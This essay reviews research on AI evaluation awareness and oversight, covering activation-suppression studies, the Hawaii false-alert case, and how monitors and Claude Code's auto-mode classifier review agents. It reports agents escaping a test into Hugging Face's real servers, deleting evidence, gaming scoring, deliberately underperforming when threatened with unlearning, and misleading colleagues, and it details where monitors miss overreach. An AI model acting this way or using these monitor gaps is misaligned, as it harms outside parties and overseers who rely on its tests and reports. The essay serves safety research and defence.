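Some runs are hard to sort. Järviniemi and colleagues found that models in their hundred hacking scenarios often described internet services as real in one part of a transcript and as simulated in another. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic looked for this in audits of Claude Mythos Preview, using a tool that translates the model's internal activity into words. About 7.6% of the model's turns showed some sign of recognising an evaluation, but the model wrote nothing about it in most of them, so a researcher who discarded only the runs that mentioned a test would have kept most of these turns.

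### Suppressing the signals inside a model

A better experiment changes the model's belief but keeps the scenario the same. Anthropic tried to do this in Sonnet 4.5 by editing its activations. Researchers gave the model two prompts, "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario", and subtracted the activations for the second from those for the first. The result is a direction that roughly represents "fictional, as opposed to real". During a test, the researchers pushed the model's activations in the opposite direction, which weakened this representation without changing the prompt.

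They made four signals this way, from pairs of prompts. They took ten more from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into components with recognisable meanings. The ten included "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream".

The main trial used 100 scenarios in which the model could gain from wrongdoing. Without any editing, Sonnet 4.5 said more than 80% of the time that it was in a test, and it never misbehaved. Suppressing any of the 14 signals made it mention tests less often. Suppressing some of them also made it misbehave. The highest rate was 8% or 9% of the scenarios, and for most signals it was 5% or less.

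The highest of 14 results probably overstates the effect, since chance partly determines which result is highest. But when the researchers pushed the activations in ten random directions with comparable force, the model never misbehaved, so general damage to the model is unlikely to explain the misbehavior.

The effect varied widely between sets of scenarios. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, Sonnet 4.5 always mentioned a test, and suppression raised misbehaviour from zero to a few percent. In scenarios about financial crimes, it mentioned a test only 10% of the time, and suppression produced no misbehaviour.

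These results roughly indicate how much test recognition had improved Sonnet 4.5's scores. The older Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the first set of scenarios and more than 40% of the sabotage scenarios. The most effective suppression closed most of the gap between the two models in the first set, but very little of it in the sabotage set. Anthropic concludes that recognition explains only part of the improvement. Suppression may have been incomplete, which would make recognition look less important than it was.

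One scenario shows how a model might recognise a test without saying so in its text. The model is an assistant at a company that has been sharing confidential techniques with students. A compliance scan is about to uncover the model's part in this, and a maintenance window would let it delete the evidence without leaving a log. The unedited Sonnet 4.5 refused to delete anything and did not mention a test. When researchers suppressed a signal associated with testing, it did its routine work and then deleted the files. The unedited model may have silently recognised the test. But the edited model also skipped its usual reasoning about whether to delete the files, and Anthropic notes that the editing may just have made it think less well.

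### When "fictional" makes a model more careful

In Anthropic's longer audits of Sonnet 4.5, suppressing the signal for either "fictional, as opposed to real" or "fake or suspicious content" increased several kinds of bad behaviour. If believing a scenario is simulated makes a model less careful because there seem to be no real victims, suppressing a signal for fiction should have improved its behaviour.

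The difference may lie in why the material seems to have been invented. If an office assistant reads an obviously invented email about its own replacement, somebody most likely wrote it to see how the assistant would react. The organisers of a hacking exercise most likely built an obviously invented website as a target. Both agents may correctly conclude that the material is fake, but only the office assistant has a reason to behave especially well. In the replays of the Claude incidents, the unreleased research model never backed off when researchers wrote into its reasoning that it was in a simulation.

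This explanation fits both sets of results, but nobody has tested it directly. A researcher could use the same invented company in an office task and a hacking exercise, suppress the same signal in both, and see whether the model's behaviour changes in opposite directions. Signals derived from a few sentences are also imprecise. The signal for fiction could partly encode the model's belief that it is being tested, in which case suppressing it would weaken both beliefs.

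The extra misbehaviour in these audits was mostly following harmful instructions or going along with leading situations. Anthropic saw no sign that Sonnet 4.5 was pursuing a secret goal or trying to fool its evaluators. The company suspects that recognising a test mainly brings the model's ethical principles to mind. If so, a test scenario may accidentally remind the model to be careful in a way that ordinary work wouldn't.

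Anthropic repeated the experiment on an early version of Mythos Preview using three signals: one for being tested, one for being monitored, and one for behaving differently when observed. Misbehaviour rose moderately, mostly because the model became more willing to help with harmful requests. The effects on power-seeking and self-preservation were limited. Even at its worst, the edited model misbehaved less than unedited Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

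Mythos Preview rarely seemed to suspect it was being tested during real work. Anthropic found internal signs of this suspicion in seven of about 2,700 turns of coding done at the company, or roughly 0.3%. It warns that the rate could be higher in higher-stakes real work, which tends to resemble its audits more closely.

Later models recognise tests more readily. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more than earlier models, though this has had "only modest behavioral effects" so far. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5, published in June, reports that the model recognises tests at significant rates and does not always say so. It rates the model's alignment as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8, but in AISI's hacking scenarios later that year, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to outsiders far more often than Opus 4.8 did. Standard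 audits evidently missed the difference behind this result, and a small effect of test recognition in such audits is weak evidence of how an agent will act when it thinks it has permission to attack.

### When a good score has bad consequences

Models that recognise a test do not always try to impress the people running it. Chaudhary (2026), in *Finding Ceiling of Evaluation-Awareness*, gave models a folder with a file of questions and a document describing the evaluation. The control document warned that a low score would lead to "unlearning", in which the developer would remove some of the model's abilities. A second document threatened unlearning if the model scored above 50%. For a third version, Chaudhary had another AI model rewrite the threat for up to ten rounds to make it more persuasive. The rewritten documents contained invented science and statements from models that had supposedly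 already lost their abilities.

GPT-4o-mini answered 97.8% of simple arithmetic questions correctly with either the control document or the plain threat, but only 4% with the rewritten threat. Claude 3.5 Haiku's score fell from 99.8% to 26.5% on arithmetic but barely changed on programming problems. Spoiling a program takes more work than spoiling a multiple-choice answer, which only requires picking another letter.

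Chaudhary presents the drop as a measure of how far a prompt can increase evaluation awareness. But the control document also described an evaluation, so the models had reason to believe they were being tested in every version. The versions differed mainly in what the models expected to happen if they did well, and in how alarming the document made that outcome sound. This supports the idea that a model's response to a test depends on what it thinks the test will lead to.

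To test whether the reasoning affected the answers, Chaudhary replaced the reasoning from the threatened runs with reasoning from the control runs. The models then answered correctly 99.3% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the control reasoning contained the correct solution.

The written reasoning did not always match the answer either. On a set of harder science questions, GPT-4o-mini often wrote a plan to answer wrongly and then submitted the correct answer. These models date from 2024, so the effect may be larger or smaller in current ones.

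### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during a cybersecurity evaluation. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (Slocum, Palan and colleagues, 2026) divides the incident into four steps, following the account OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference.

The incident began with an agent whose task was impossible without internet access, which it didn't have. The agent tried to get access through Artifactory, a server that stored software packages for OpenAI's internal use, and left test files there. Another agent, stuck on its own task, noticed files like these and posted a request for help. Other agents replied with working attack methods. Finally, an agent used one of these methods to leave OpenAI's network and reach an answer key on Hugging Face's servers.

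Some agents correctly recognised that they were in ExploitGym, a well-known public test of hacking ability, but the servers they broke into were real and belonged to another company. They kept probing Hugging Face after they had the answer key. METR's investigation suggests that they may have wanted to learn how the scoring worked or had a general tendency to explore whatever they could reach.

Slocum and colleagues built a simplified, sealed version of each step and tested publicly available models on it, with 64 runs per step. In the first task, the agent had to fill in missing blood test results from online files but had no internet access. GLM 5.2, a Chinese model, tried to trick the package server into fetching the files in all 64 runs. It expressed reservations about hacking in only two runs, and went ahead both times, but it objected to making up the missing data in 47.

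GLM 5.2's greater reluctance to fabricate data than to hack may be connected to what the models thought was being tested. Across the four tasks, many agents suspected that the situation was artificial. Most often, they thought they were being tested on whether they would invent an answer to an impossible question. An agent that believes this has a good reason to avoid inventing data but no particular reason to avoid hacking. GLM 5.2 may also just object more to fabrication, regardless of any test.

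Agents sometimes thought instead that they were being tested on ability or creative problem-solving. In one run, this belief led GLM 5.2 to try more inventive attacks outside the task's limits. Agents rarely thought their alignment was being tested, the belief most likely to have restrained them.

The task about asking other agents for help gave an even clearer example. Some agents broke into the commercial service that hosted the experiment, downloaded its code and read how the scoring worked. They inferred that posting a request for help would raise their score, and posted one, even though this was the misbehaviour under study. Knowing about the test made these agents misbehave because they misunderstood which behaviour the researchers wanted. Slocum and colleagues excluded these runs from their results.

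They do not think awareness of the test was the main cause of the hacking, but they did not vary what the agents believed. The rate of attempted cheating was nearly 100%, so comparing suspicious runs with unsuspicious ones would reveal little. Anthropic's own simplified version of the attack is more informative on this point, because the standard models there knew they were in an evaluation and never attacked.

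### Agents that notice only the clock

In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) tried to separate agents that suspect an evaluation from agents that merely notice a simulation. Their experiment simulates a company chat in which AI agents represent employees and decide who will work on which task. Two employees privately refuse to work with the same colleague. Their agents have to avoid those pairings, keep the reason secret and answer when others ask why, which gives them a motive to mislead.

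Five agents took part in each of the 70 runs with open-weight models, making 350 agents in all. The researchers classed 26% of them as suspecting an evaluation because these agents treated the situation, the people or the data as constructed. Another 11% noticed only how the environment worked, and most of these remarked that the clock moved forward whenever they used a tool. The other 63% mentioned neither.

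Suspicion made little difference to deception. Among the agents for the two employees with the secret, 34 of the 41 that suspected an evaluation misled the others (83%), compared with 66 of the 89 that noticed nothing (74%). Of the ten that noticed only the simulation, seven misled the others. Most of the gap came from two DeepSeek models, which often suspected evaluations and often misled people, whether or not they were suspicious in a given run. Taraz and colleagues say the sample is large enough to rule out a large effect but not a modest one.

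The experiment's categories do not correspond exactly to evaluation awareness and simulation belief. Of the 90 agents in the "suspects an evaluation" group, 58 thought that the people, the world or the data were made up, which is simulation belief. Agents that noticed only the odd clock had not concluded that their colleagues were unreal. The experiment therefore cannot show what happens when an agent doubts that the people around it are real but doesn't think anyone is judging it.

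Taraz and colleagues also found that such beliefs are easy to overcount. A language model first picked out 3,768 sentences that seemed to show awareness, but only 1,417 of them treated the world as constructed. Many of the others accurately described the agent's situation, such as waking only when a message arrives.

### The missing experiment on staging and production

None of these studies takes an ordinary task and changes only the label from "staging" to "production", and no other published experiment appears to do so. The claim that a "staging" label makes an agent careless during routine work therefore rests on incidents such as the one at PocketOS and on analogy with security exercises.

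Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, come close in one respect, because they varied the stated importance of routine tasks. Ten models worked on seven jobs, such as submitting a training run before a deadline or continuing a software deployment during maintenance. Each job had an official procedure and a tempting shortcut that the rules usually prohibited. The researchers ran each job in eight versions, for 1,680 runs in total.

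Blocking the official procedure raised the number of runs in which the models took the shortcut from 4 in 210 to 37 in 210, an increase of 15.7 percentage points. Vague rules raised the rate by 4.8 points, and telling the models that success was critical did not change it.

A "production" label could still have an effect despite this result. The critical version emphasised the consequences of failing the task, while a "production" label implies that the agent's actions could cause damage. The basic rate was also only about 2%, so even a warning that made every model perfectly careful would have lowered it by only about two points.

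The study does show that researchers can build ordinary tasks without making models openly suspicious. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear statements of test awareness in only 11 of the 1,680 runs. The model avoided the shortcut in ten of these, but 11 runs are too few to support a conclusion. Other models may also have been suspicious without writing it down.

*Designing for Doubt* (2026), a study of agents that stop when they are uncertain, includes a mock server list that could be a starting point for a test. The list has two production machines and one staging machine, and it comes with tools for restarting servers and deleting databases. But the only database server is a production machine, so an agent that took more care with it might be responding to the database rather than the label. A fair test would need to put both labels on the same machine in different runs.

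The most useful version would also vary what the machine can reach. In half the runs under each label, the saved password would open a disposable database, and in the other half, a simulated copy of the live one. An agent that relies on the label would delete data whenever it reads "staging", while one that checks the connection would behave the same under either label. Researchers could record how often each model inspects the address, asks a question, makes a backup or deletes something.

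Small trials could easily miss an effect. Suppose an agent deletes live data in 5% of runs under a "production" label and 10% under "staging". Researchers would need about 435 runs under each label for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A trial of that size is feasible for a short task in a mock environment, and is smaller than several of the studies above.

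### The direction of the effect in each study

In the table, "none" means that the researchers observed or sorted the models' beliefs without changing them. The last two rows cover the replays of the real incidents.

| Study | What the researchers changed | Method | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test statements cited by Anthropic | None | Noted when models said they were being evaluated | Models that mentioned a test rarely did harm |
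| Anthropic, Sonnet 4.5 | Recognition of tests and fiction | Suppressed internal signals | Harm rose from 0% to at most 8–9% in one set of scenarios, and not at all in another |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview | Recognition of tests and monitoring | Suppressed internal signals | Harm rose moderately, mainly through help with misuse |
| Chaudhary | Expected result of a high score | Rewrote a document about the evaluation | Scores fell, in one case from 97.8% to 4% |
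| Slocum and colleagues | None | Counted statements about tests | Nearly all agents tried to cheat, so belief had little room to matter |
| Taraz and colleagues | None | Compared suspicious and unsuspicious agents | Little difference in deception (83% and 74%) |
| Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues | Stated importance of the task | Changed the wording | No change in rule-breaking |
| Anthropic's research-model replays | Belief in a simulation | Wrote the opening of the model's reasoning | The model backed off 0% of the time when the opening called the situation a simulation and 100% when it called it real |
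| AISI's Mythos 5 replays | Belief that the maintainer was simulated | Added up to 16 accurate facts | The model more often admitted possible harm but did not attack less |

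## Human supervisors and the words "test" and "exercise"

Human supervisors read the same labels as the agents they oversee. If the word "test" makes them less watchful too, they are less likely to stop an agent that has misjudged its environment. Much of the evidence on this is indirect. One thoroughly investigated example comes from emergency management, where the person who caused the damage apparently mistook an exercise for a real attack.

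### The false missile alert in Hawaii

On the morning of 13 January 2018, the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency sent a false alert to phones, televisions and radios across the state, warning that a ballistic missile was on its way. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasters and phone companies, opened an inquiry. Wiley (2018) presented the inquiry's preliminary findings on 30 January in *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii*.

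The agency's night-shift supervisor had decided to run an unannounced missile drill during the 8 a.m. change of shift, when staff would find a real warning hardest to handle. At 8:05 the supervisor phoned the day shift, pretending to be US Pacific Command, and played a recording that began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", as the agency's procedure required. Contrary to the procedure, the recording also contained the text of a live alert, including the sentence "this is not a drill".

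Three warning officers heard the call on a speakerphone. The officer at the alert terminal later wrote that they had heard "this is not a drill" but not "exercise", and had believed the threat was real. The others heard "exercise" and knew it was a drill. At 8:07, the officer at the terminal picked the live alert from a menu that listed live and test alerts together. The software then displayed the same prompt it used for tests, "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?", and the officer clicked "yes".

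The staff learned of the mistake about a minute later, when the officer's own phone sounded the alarm. At 8:12 they cancelled the alert, which stopped equipment from repeating it but sent no notice that it was false. At 8:20 the agency posted a correction on Facebook and Twitter, but it had none ready to send to phones and televisions. *False Ballistic Missile Alert Investigation for January 13, 2018* (Oliveira, 2018), the state's own inquiry, reports that the agency also wrongly believed it first had to consult the federal emergency agency, FEMA. When the agency reached FEMA, the two agreed on the type of message within 45 seconds. The correction went out at 8:45, 38 minutes after the alert.

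If the officer's account is true, the word "exercise" did not make them careless, because they never took it in. The FCC could not interview the officer, and in January Wiley left open the possibility that the officer had known it was a drill and sent the live alert by accident, which would have been carelessness during a test. By April the FCC had accepted the officer's account. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC’s final report on false missile alert cites human error* quotes the FCC's conclusion that the employee "believed that the missile threat was real".

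The supporting evidence is inconclusive. The officer correctly remembered the words "this is not a drill", but someone who knew it was a drill could have remembered them too. Colleagues told Oliveira that the officer had confused drills with real events at least twice before, which makes a third confusion more plausible. They also said the officer sat still when told to cancel the alert, as someone might who still expected a missile or who had just realised what they had done.

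Whatever the officer believed, the drill was correctly called an exercise but was more dangerous than that name suggested. On the agency's checklist, most steps, such as sounding the sirens, were marked "Simulated". Activating the alert system was marked "Actual" because staff really did send a message at that point. It was supposed to be a test message that went no further than FEMA's computers, but they sent it with the same software and login as a live alert, so one wrong choice from a menu could send an alert to the whole state.

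There is some evidence that the agency's managers had become too relaxed about drills. Its staff had practised the missile checklist 26 times, and KCUR's *FCC On Hawaii's Bogus Alert* (2018) reports that they ran six missile drills eight days before the false alert. The day-shift supervisor heard about the drill on the day of the false alert only minutes beforehand, thought it was for the night shift, and was out of the room when it began. Other emergency agencies told the FCC that they would not tolerate a drill without proper supervision. But the supervisor was absent because of a misunderstanding, and the agency's rules were just as loose for real attacks, since they let one person send a live alert alone.

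Both inquiries recommended dropping "this is not a drill" from drills. Oliveira also wanted the software's confirmation prompt to name the alert, for example by asking whether the user wanted to send a "Real World Ballistic Missile Alert". Such a prompt would probably have stopped an officer who had chosen the wrong menu item, but not one who meant to warn the public.

A second signature would have helped in either case. In *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, the FCC's testimony to a US Senate committee, McGinnis (2018) points out that only one employee thought the attack was real, so a second officer would have refused to sign. Hawaii's agency decided to require two officers for every alert and test. Since nearly everything they sign will be a test, the second officer may start agreeing out of habit.

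### The exchange of 11 September 2001

NORAD, the joint air defence command of the United States and Canada, had scheduled an exercise for 11 September 2001 in which its staff would respond to an imaginary bomber attack. *The 9/11 Commission Report* (2004) quotes a phone call that reached NORAD's northeastern sector at 8:37 that morning. The caller, from the regional air traffic control centre Boston Center, reported a hijacked aircraft and asked for fighters. The person who answered asked, "Is this real-world or exercise?" The caller replied that it was neither an exercise nor a test, and the sector ordered two fighters to battle stations.

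The Commission investigated whether preparations for the exercise had weakened the military's response and found that, if anything, they had sped it up, because the exercise had brought in extra staff. General Ralph Eberhart, NORAD's commander, testified that adjusting to the real situation "took about 30 seconds". He had a reason to understate the delay, but the recorded exchange was short. The military had much bigger problems that morning. It received only nine minutes' notice before the first plane struck, and it could not tell the fighters where to go because the hijackers had switched off the equipment that identified the plane on radar.

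The word "exercise" caused little trouble here because the person who was unsure asked someone who knew. The officer in Hawaii could also have asked colleagues in the same room, who knew the answer, but felt sure and so had no reason to.

These two cases are weak evidence about supervisors of AI agents. People who staff a warning centre train for real calls, and they know that ignoring a real attack could be far worse than responding to a false one. Someone who supervises a coding agent has usually seen hundreds of harmless requests and is trying to do other work.

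### How evaluators watched their tests before July 2026

Until the summer of 2026, Anthropic monitored its agents' ordinary work more systematically than their tests. It reviewed the activity of the coding agents its employees used, and it put the most autonomous ones in sandboxes or had software check their actions. Anthropic admitted in August that this effort had missed "evaluations—and third-party evaluations above all". It had monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but it had usually only run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. It had relied largely on the configuration of the environment to keep the tests harmless, with no second protection.

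Serious failures could therefore go unnoticed for days or months. Anthropic took from January to August to find the Opus 4.6 checkpoint's break-in, and AISI took about three days to notice its agents' attacks on outsiders.

This is fairly good evidence that organisations supervise less when they believe they are running a test, but it doesn't show that the word "test" is the cause. If a sandbox really is closed, it is reasonable to review only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Irregular points out that hacking tests are also unusually hard to monitor, because existing tools flag most of the attacks that a model is supposed to make. A company could have taken the risk seriously and still lacked a practical way to watch every run.

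The clearer failure is that nobody checked the assumption behind the light supervision. Anthropic now asks its partners to verify before every evaluation that the environment is isolated. Partners should also have the model try to break out, under close human supervision, before they begin. Irregular plans to record each exercise's set-up and assumptions with its customers, and is forming a team to challenge the company's beliefs about containment. These measures would help even if everyone involved still thought of the exercises as tests.

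Anthropic found that its human reviewers had also dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms. The company uses software to look for faults in the environments where it trains its models, such as tasks that a model can pass by cheating, and a person then decides whether each warning is valid. The reviewers' mistakes left faulty environments in training for longer than necessary. Anthropic doesn't say how often this happened or why.

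Workload is a more likely explanation than the word "training". By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing new environments faster than it could vet them. In April it stopped changing its environments for about a month to catch up, and found faults in more than 10% of those in use. A reviewer who dismisses most warnings to get through them will look right if most warnings are false, but real faults were evidently common here. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

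### How people answer an agent's requests for permission

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, normally asks its user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Users approve 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). The company attributes the high rate partly to approval fatigue, in which people who face many requests stop paying close attention to what they approve.

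The approval rate alone can't establish how carefully users review requests. If 30 of every 1,000 requests were dangerous, users would approve 97% whether they rejected exactly those 30 or 30 at random. The rise from 93% to 97% doesn't prove that people have become more careless either, since the agent may have improved or may be asking about different things.

Users seem to pay more attention to some questions than to others. When Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task, they reject it 39% of the time. A plan appears less often and is easier to understand than a line of code, though people may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which are text instructions to the computer's operating system. A quarter of interactive sessions began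 with the checks off.

To measure attention directly, Anthropic had an outside firm run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. The testers used the agent in an environment built for the study, and partway through each session the firm replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect on any system. The command was rejected by 143 testers (13.6%). The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session, but about 5% among testers who had already answered 50 or more requests.

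With more than a thousand testers, the low overall rate is unlikely to be a fluke. The decline over the session fits approval fatigue, but some of it could have another cause. Testers who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start, and Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomized the position of the dangerous command.

Anthropic had a product to promote with these results. It published them when it announced that "auto mode", in which software reviews the agent's actions so the user doesn't have to, would become the default for most of its subscribers. The software blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had rejected only six of the 116 it let through, so in this experiment a person who checked everything after the software would have added very little. Someone who received only a few requests a day might do better.

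Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions where users approved actions themselves, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This comparison is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. An AI model also graded the harm.

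Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. This is sensible advice, but users can follow it only if they know when an action affects production. At PocketOS, Crane had good reason to think that his agent was working in staging. Agents can honestly make the same mistake, and Anthropic's March article gives the example of an agent thinking that a shared resource is only for testing. When the agent and its user both rely on the label, the user's approval is not an independent check.

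### How to measure the effect of the label on an approver

Every tester in Anthropic's experiment worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated. They may have been careless because they knew no real project was at risk, but being judged may also have made them more careful. Because these conditions were the same for everyone, the experiment can't show how much either mattered.

A small change to the design would isolate the label's effect. Researchers could show "staging" at the top of the screen to one group of experienced developers and "production" to another. Partway through the session, both groups would receive the same request to empty a database table. The request would include the address of the live database, which all the developers would have seen in their instructions. Anyone who checked the address would know the request was dangerous, whichever label they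 saw.

The main measure would be the share of each group that rejected the request. Researchers should also count the harmless requests each group rejected, since a "production" label might make people suspicious of everything without making them read more carefully. Recording how long people spend on each request, and whether they open the connection details, would help distinguish close reading from general suspicion.

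Suppose that 13.6% of the "production" group rejected the dangerous request, as in Anthropic's experiment, and that the "staging" label halved that rate. Researchers would need about 310 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, as in the agent trial proposed earlier. If the label reduced the rate only to 10%, they would need about 1,260 in each.

A third group could see a plain description of the effect instead of an environment label, such as "This will delete 40,000 customer records, and the latest backup is three months old". This would test whether people are inattentive whatever they read or mostly lack information they can use quickly. Three groups of 310 would still be a smaller study than Anthropic's.

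The hardest part would be making the "production" label believable. People who have signed up for a study know they can't destroy a real company's data, so they may ignore both labels. An employer could instead insert an occasional fake request into its developers' normal work, much as many companies send their staff fake phishing emails. The developers would agree to this in advance without knowing when it would happen, and approving a fake request would do nothing. Over several months each developer would see requests under both labels, so researchers could compare how the same person responded to each. The employer would have to keep the fake requests rare, because developers who expected one every day would start watching for them.

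## Automated reviewers that hear the agent's account of where it is

Agents take far more actions than people can read, so developers also have software review them. The reviewer, or monitor, is often a second language model. It can work live, where it can stop a command before it runs, or offline, where it reads transcripts afterwards and passes suspicious ones to a person. An offline monitor can't prevent the first harm, but it may help prevent later ones.

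A monitor's designer decides how much of the agent's transcript the monitor reads. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report from AISI, describes monitors that review an agent's actions, its reasoning or both. A designer can also include the user's instructions and the results returned by other systems. If the instructions contain a false label, the monitor reads the same false statement as the agent. If the monitor also reads the reasoning, it sees the agent's arguments for believing that statement. The results from other systems may contain evidence against the label, such as a genuine security certificate.

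### The monitor that accepted Mythos 5's explanation

In its September assessment, Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught the first three Claude incidents. The offline monitor was Claude Opus 4.8 working from written instructions, and a second stage filtered its flags. Anthropic built the monitor mainly to catch catastrophic sabotage, but also meant it to catch unusually reckless actions.

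The monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. The model's reasoning described the environment as simulated, so the monitor classified the activity as permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the user's turns, the commands and their results, the rate rose to about 50%.

The monitor therefore did better with less information. It could still read the user's turns, which presumably included the false statement about internet access. If so, the label alone misled the monitor much less than Mythos 5's biased reasoning from the label, which the monitor had adopted.

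The 50% figure is hard to interpret because Anthropic doesn't report how often the same monitor, without the reasoning, flags a properly sealed exercise. That rate could be high. Anthropic's cyber classifiers, which it leaves out of such exercises, flagged more than 40% of the turns in each incident, including many from before the model reached the internet. If active, they would have ended each session almost immediately because the instructions described a hacking task.

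The share of actions flagged also doesn't measure the chance of catching an incident. Mythos 5 took about 1,880 actions, so even a 1% flag rate means roughly 19 flags, yet Anthropic thinks the monitor would probably have missed the incident. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* makes a related criticism of Anthropic's published tests, which report how often its monitors flag invented attacks but not how many of those flags pass the later filters and reach a person.

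How much traffic a monitor reviews also matters. According to the blog ai.rud.is (2026), which summarised Anthropic's August risk report, the Opus 4.8 monitor reviewed 25% of the high-impact commands from common coding agents, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic in which models used tools. About 50 transcripts a week reached researchers. At the end of August, Anthropic said it had extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents.

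### What the auto-mode classifier reads

Claude Code's auto mode uses a live reviewer, a classifier that does not receive the agent's reasoning. In the version Anthropic described in March, the agent could read and search files without going through the classifier. It could also edit files inside the project this way, because the user could review those edits later. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project went to the classifier, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

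The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's prose "so the agent can't talk the classifier into making a bad call". It also removes the results of the commands, because a web page or file may contain planted instructions. A separate program scans those results before the agent reads them.

Anthropic also tried letting the classifier read the agent's messages and the results, but it then did worse on a set of real actions in which the agent had overreached. When the classifier read only the commands, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

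The classifier's instructions tell it to judge what a command would really do, and whether the user authorised it. Anything the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. More than 20 default rules cover four kinds of action:

- destroying data or sending it outside
- weakening security, for example by turning off logs
- trusting things without good reason, such as outside code or credentials the agent went looking for
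- skipping review or changing resources that other people share

There are narrow exceptions, such as installing software that the project already lists. By default, the classifier trusts only the code repository the agent is working in, but users can add other trusted systems.

These rules would have suited the PocketOS case, although the agent there was Cursor and did not run under them. Searching for a token and deleting a volume unasked each break a rule, whether the volume belongs to staging or production, so the classifier would not have needed to identify the environment. It could not have done so any better than the agent, because the command named no environment and the classifier doesn't receive results.

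If a user asks to cancel "my job" and the agent picks a job number, a classifier that doesn't see the results can't determine whether the agent looked the number up or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation because removing the results protects against planted instructions.

Later versions give the classifier some facts directly. It now receives the state of the repository before a command that could discard unsaved changes to code, and it checks whether a destination is public, private or trusted before the agent sends code there. Anthropic added much of this context after Apollo Research tested auto mode with artificial attacks, and the miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the improved classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed and missed about 2% of those it had caught.

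### False alarms and misses

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. The second reviews whatever the first flagged and reasons before it answers. Anthropic measured both stages on three sets of actions.

| Set of actions | Number | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary commands by employees' agents | 10,000 | Wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
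| Real cases of overreach | 52 | Missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Invented attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes the tool bearable to use, but it lets through some of the dangerous actions that the first stage had caught. The 17% figure rests on only 52 cases, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic also collected these cases from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so they exclude overreach that nobody noticed.

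Even a 0.4% false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct blocks. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous. Among 100,000 commands, the classifier would block 83 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 400 harmless ones, so only about one block in six would be right. Auto mode handles false alarms by giving the agent the reason for the block, and the agent usually finds another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode asks the user. If no user is available, it ends the session.

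In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. For example, it might take "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history. Opus 4.7 made a similar mistake when it treated its exercise as permission to attack a real website. Hiding the agent's reasoning from a reviewer is not enough to prevent this mistake.

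An outside stress test gave much worse results. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a test of 128 scenarios that varied, among other things, how much a command could affect and whether it ran in a low-risk development environment or a high-impact shared one. Auto mode missed 81% of the 142 actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, and wrongly blocked 19.8% of the others. The classifier missed 70.3% of the overreaching actions that were sent to it. Claude Opus decided which actions counted as overreach, and humans checked its decisions.

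This is consistent with the 17%, because the two tests used different actions. Anthropic used cases that a person had already found objectionable, while the stress test also counted actions that skipped the classifier by design. The gap shows how much a miss rate depends on who chooses the cases.

### The three incidents under review

Anthropic ran the auto-mode classifier on the same three transcripts as the offline monitor. It also ran a limited number of replays of some of them, starting from the point of a block, to see what the agent would do next.

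| Incident | Offline monitor, with reasoning | Actions auto mode would have denied | After a block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Flagged about 1% of actions | 66% | Often tried something similar and met another block |
| Opus 4.7 | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack | 55% | Generally stopped attacking the real site but kept gathering information |
| Research model | Flagged the incident | 7% | Rarely continued the attack |

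Anthropic concludes that auto mode would have stopped the first two attacks but might not have prevented harm in the third. It suggests that the research model's run looked unusually like an ordinary capture-the-flag exercise, and auto mode's instructions are not to block what such an exercise is meant to involve. The task was an exercise, but the model attacked machines that weren't part of it. If Anthropic's explanation is right, the label misled the classifier even though the agent's reasoning played no part.

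The limit of 20 blocks might still have ended that session. If the blocks had been spread evenly over the run's 1,329 actions, the twentieth would have come at about action 290, long before the model attacked its first neighbour. But that stop would have been a false alarm, and would have prevented a real attack only by chance.

Anthropic reports that its newest live monitor reliably catches all these behaviours, but gives no rates. The company built the monitor after the incidents to detect unexpected internet access and attempts to leave a test environment. Its success on transcripts of those incidents is therefore weaker evidence than success on new cases would be.

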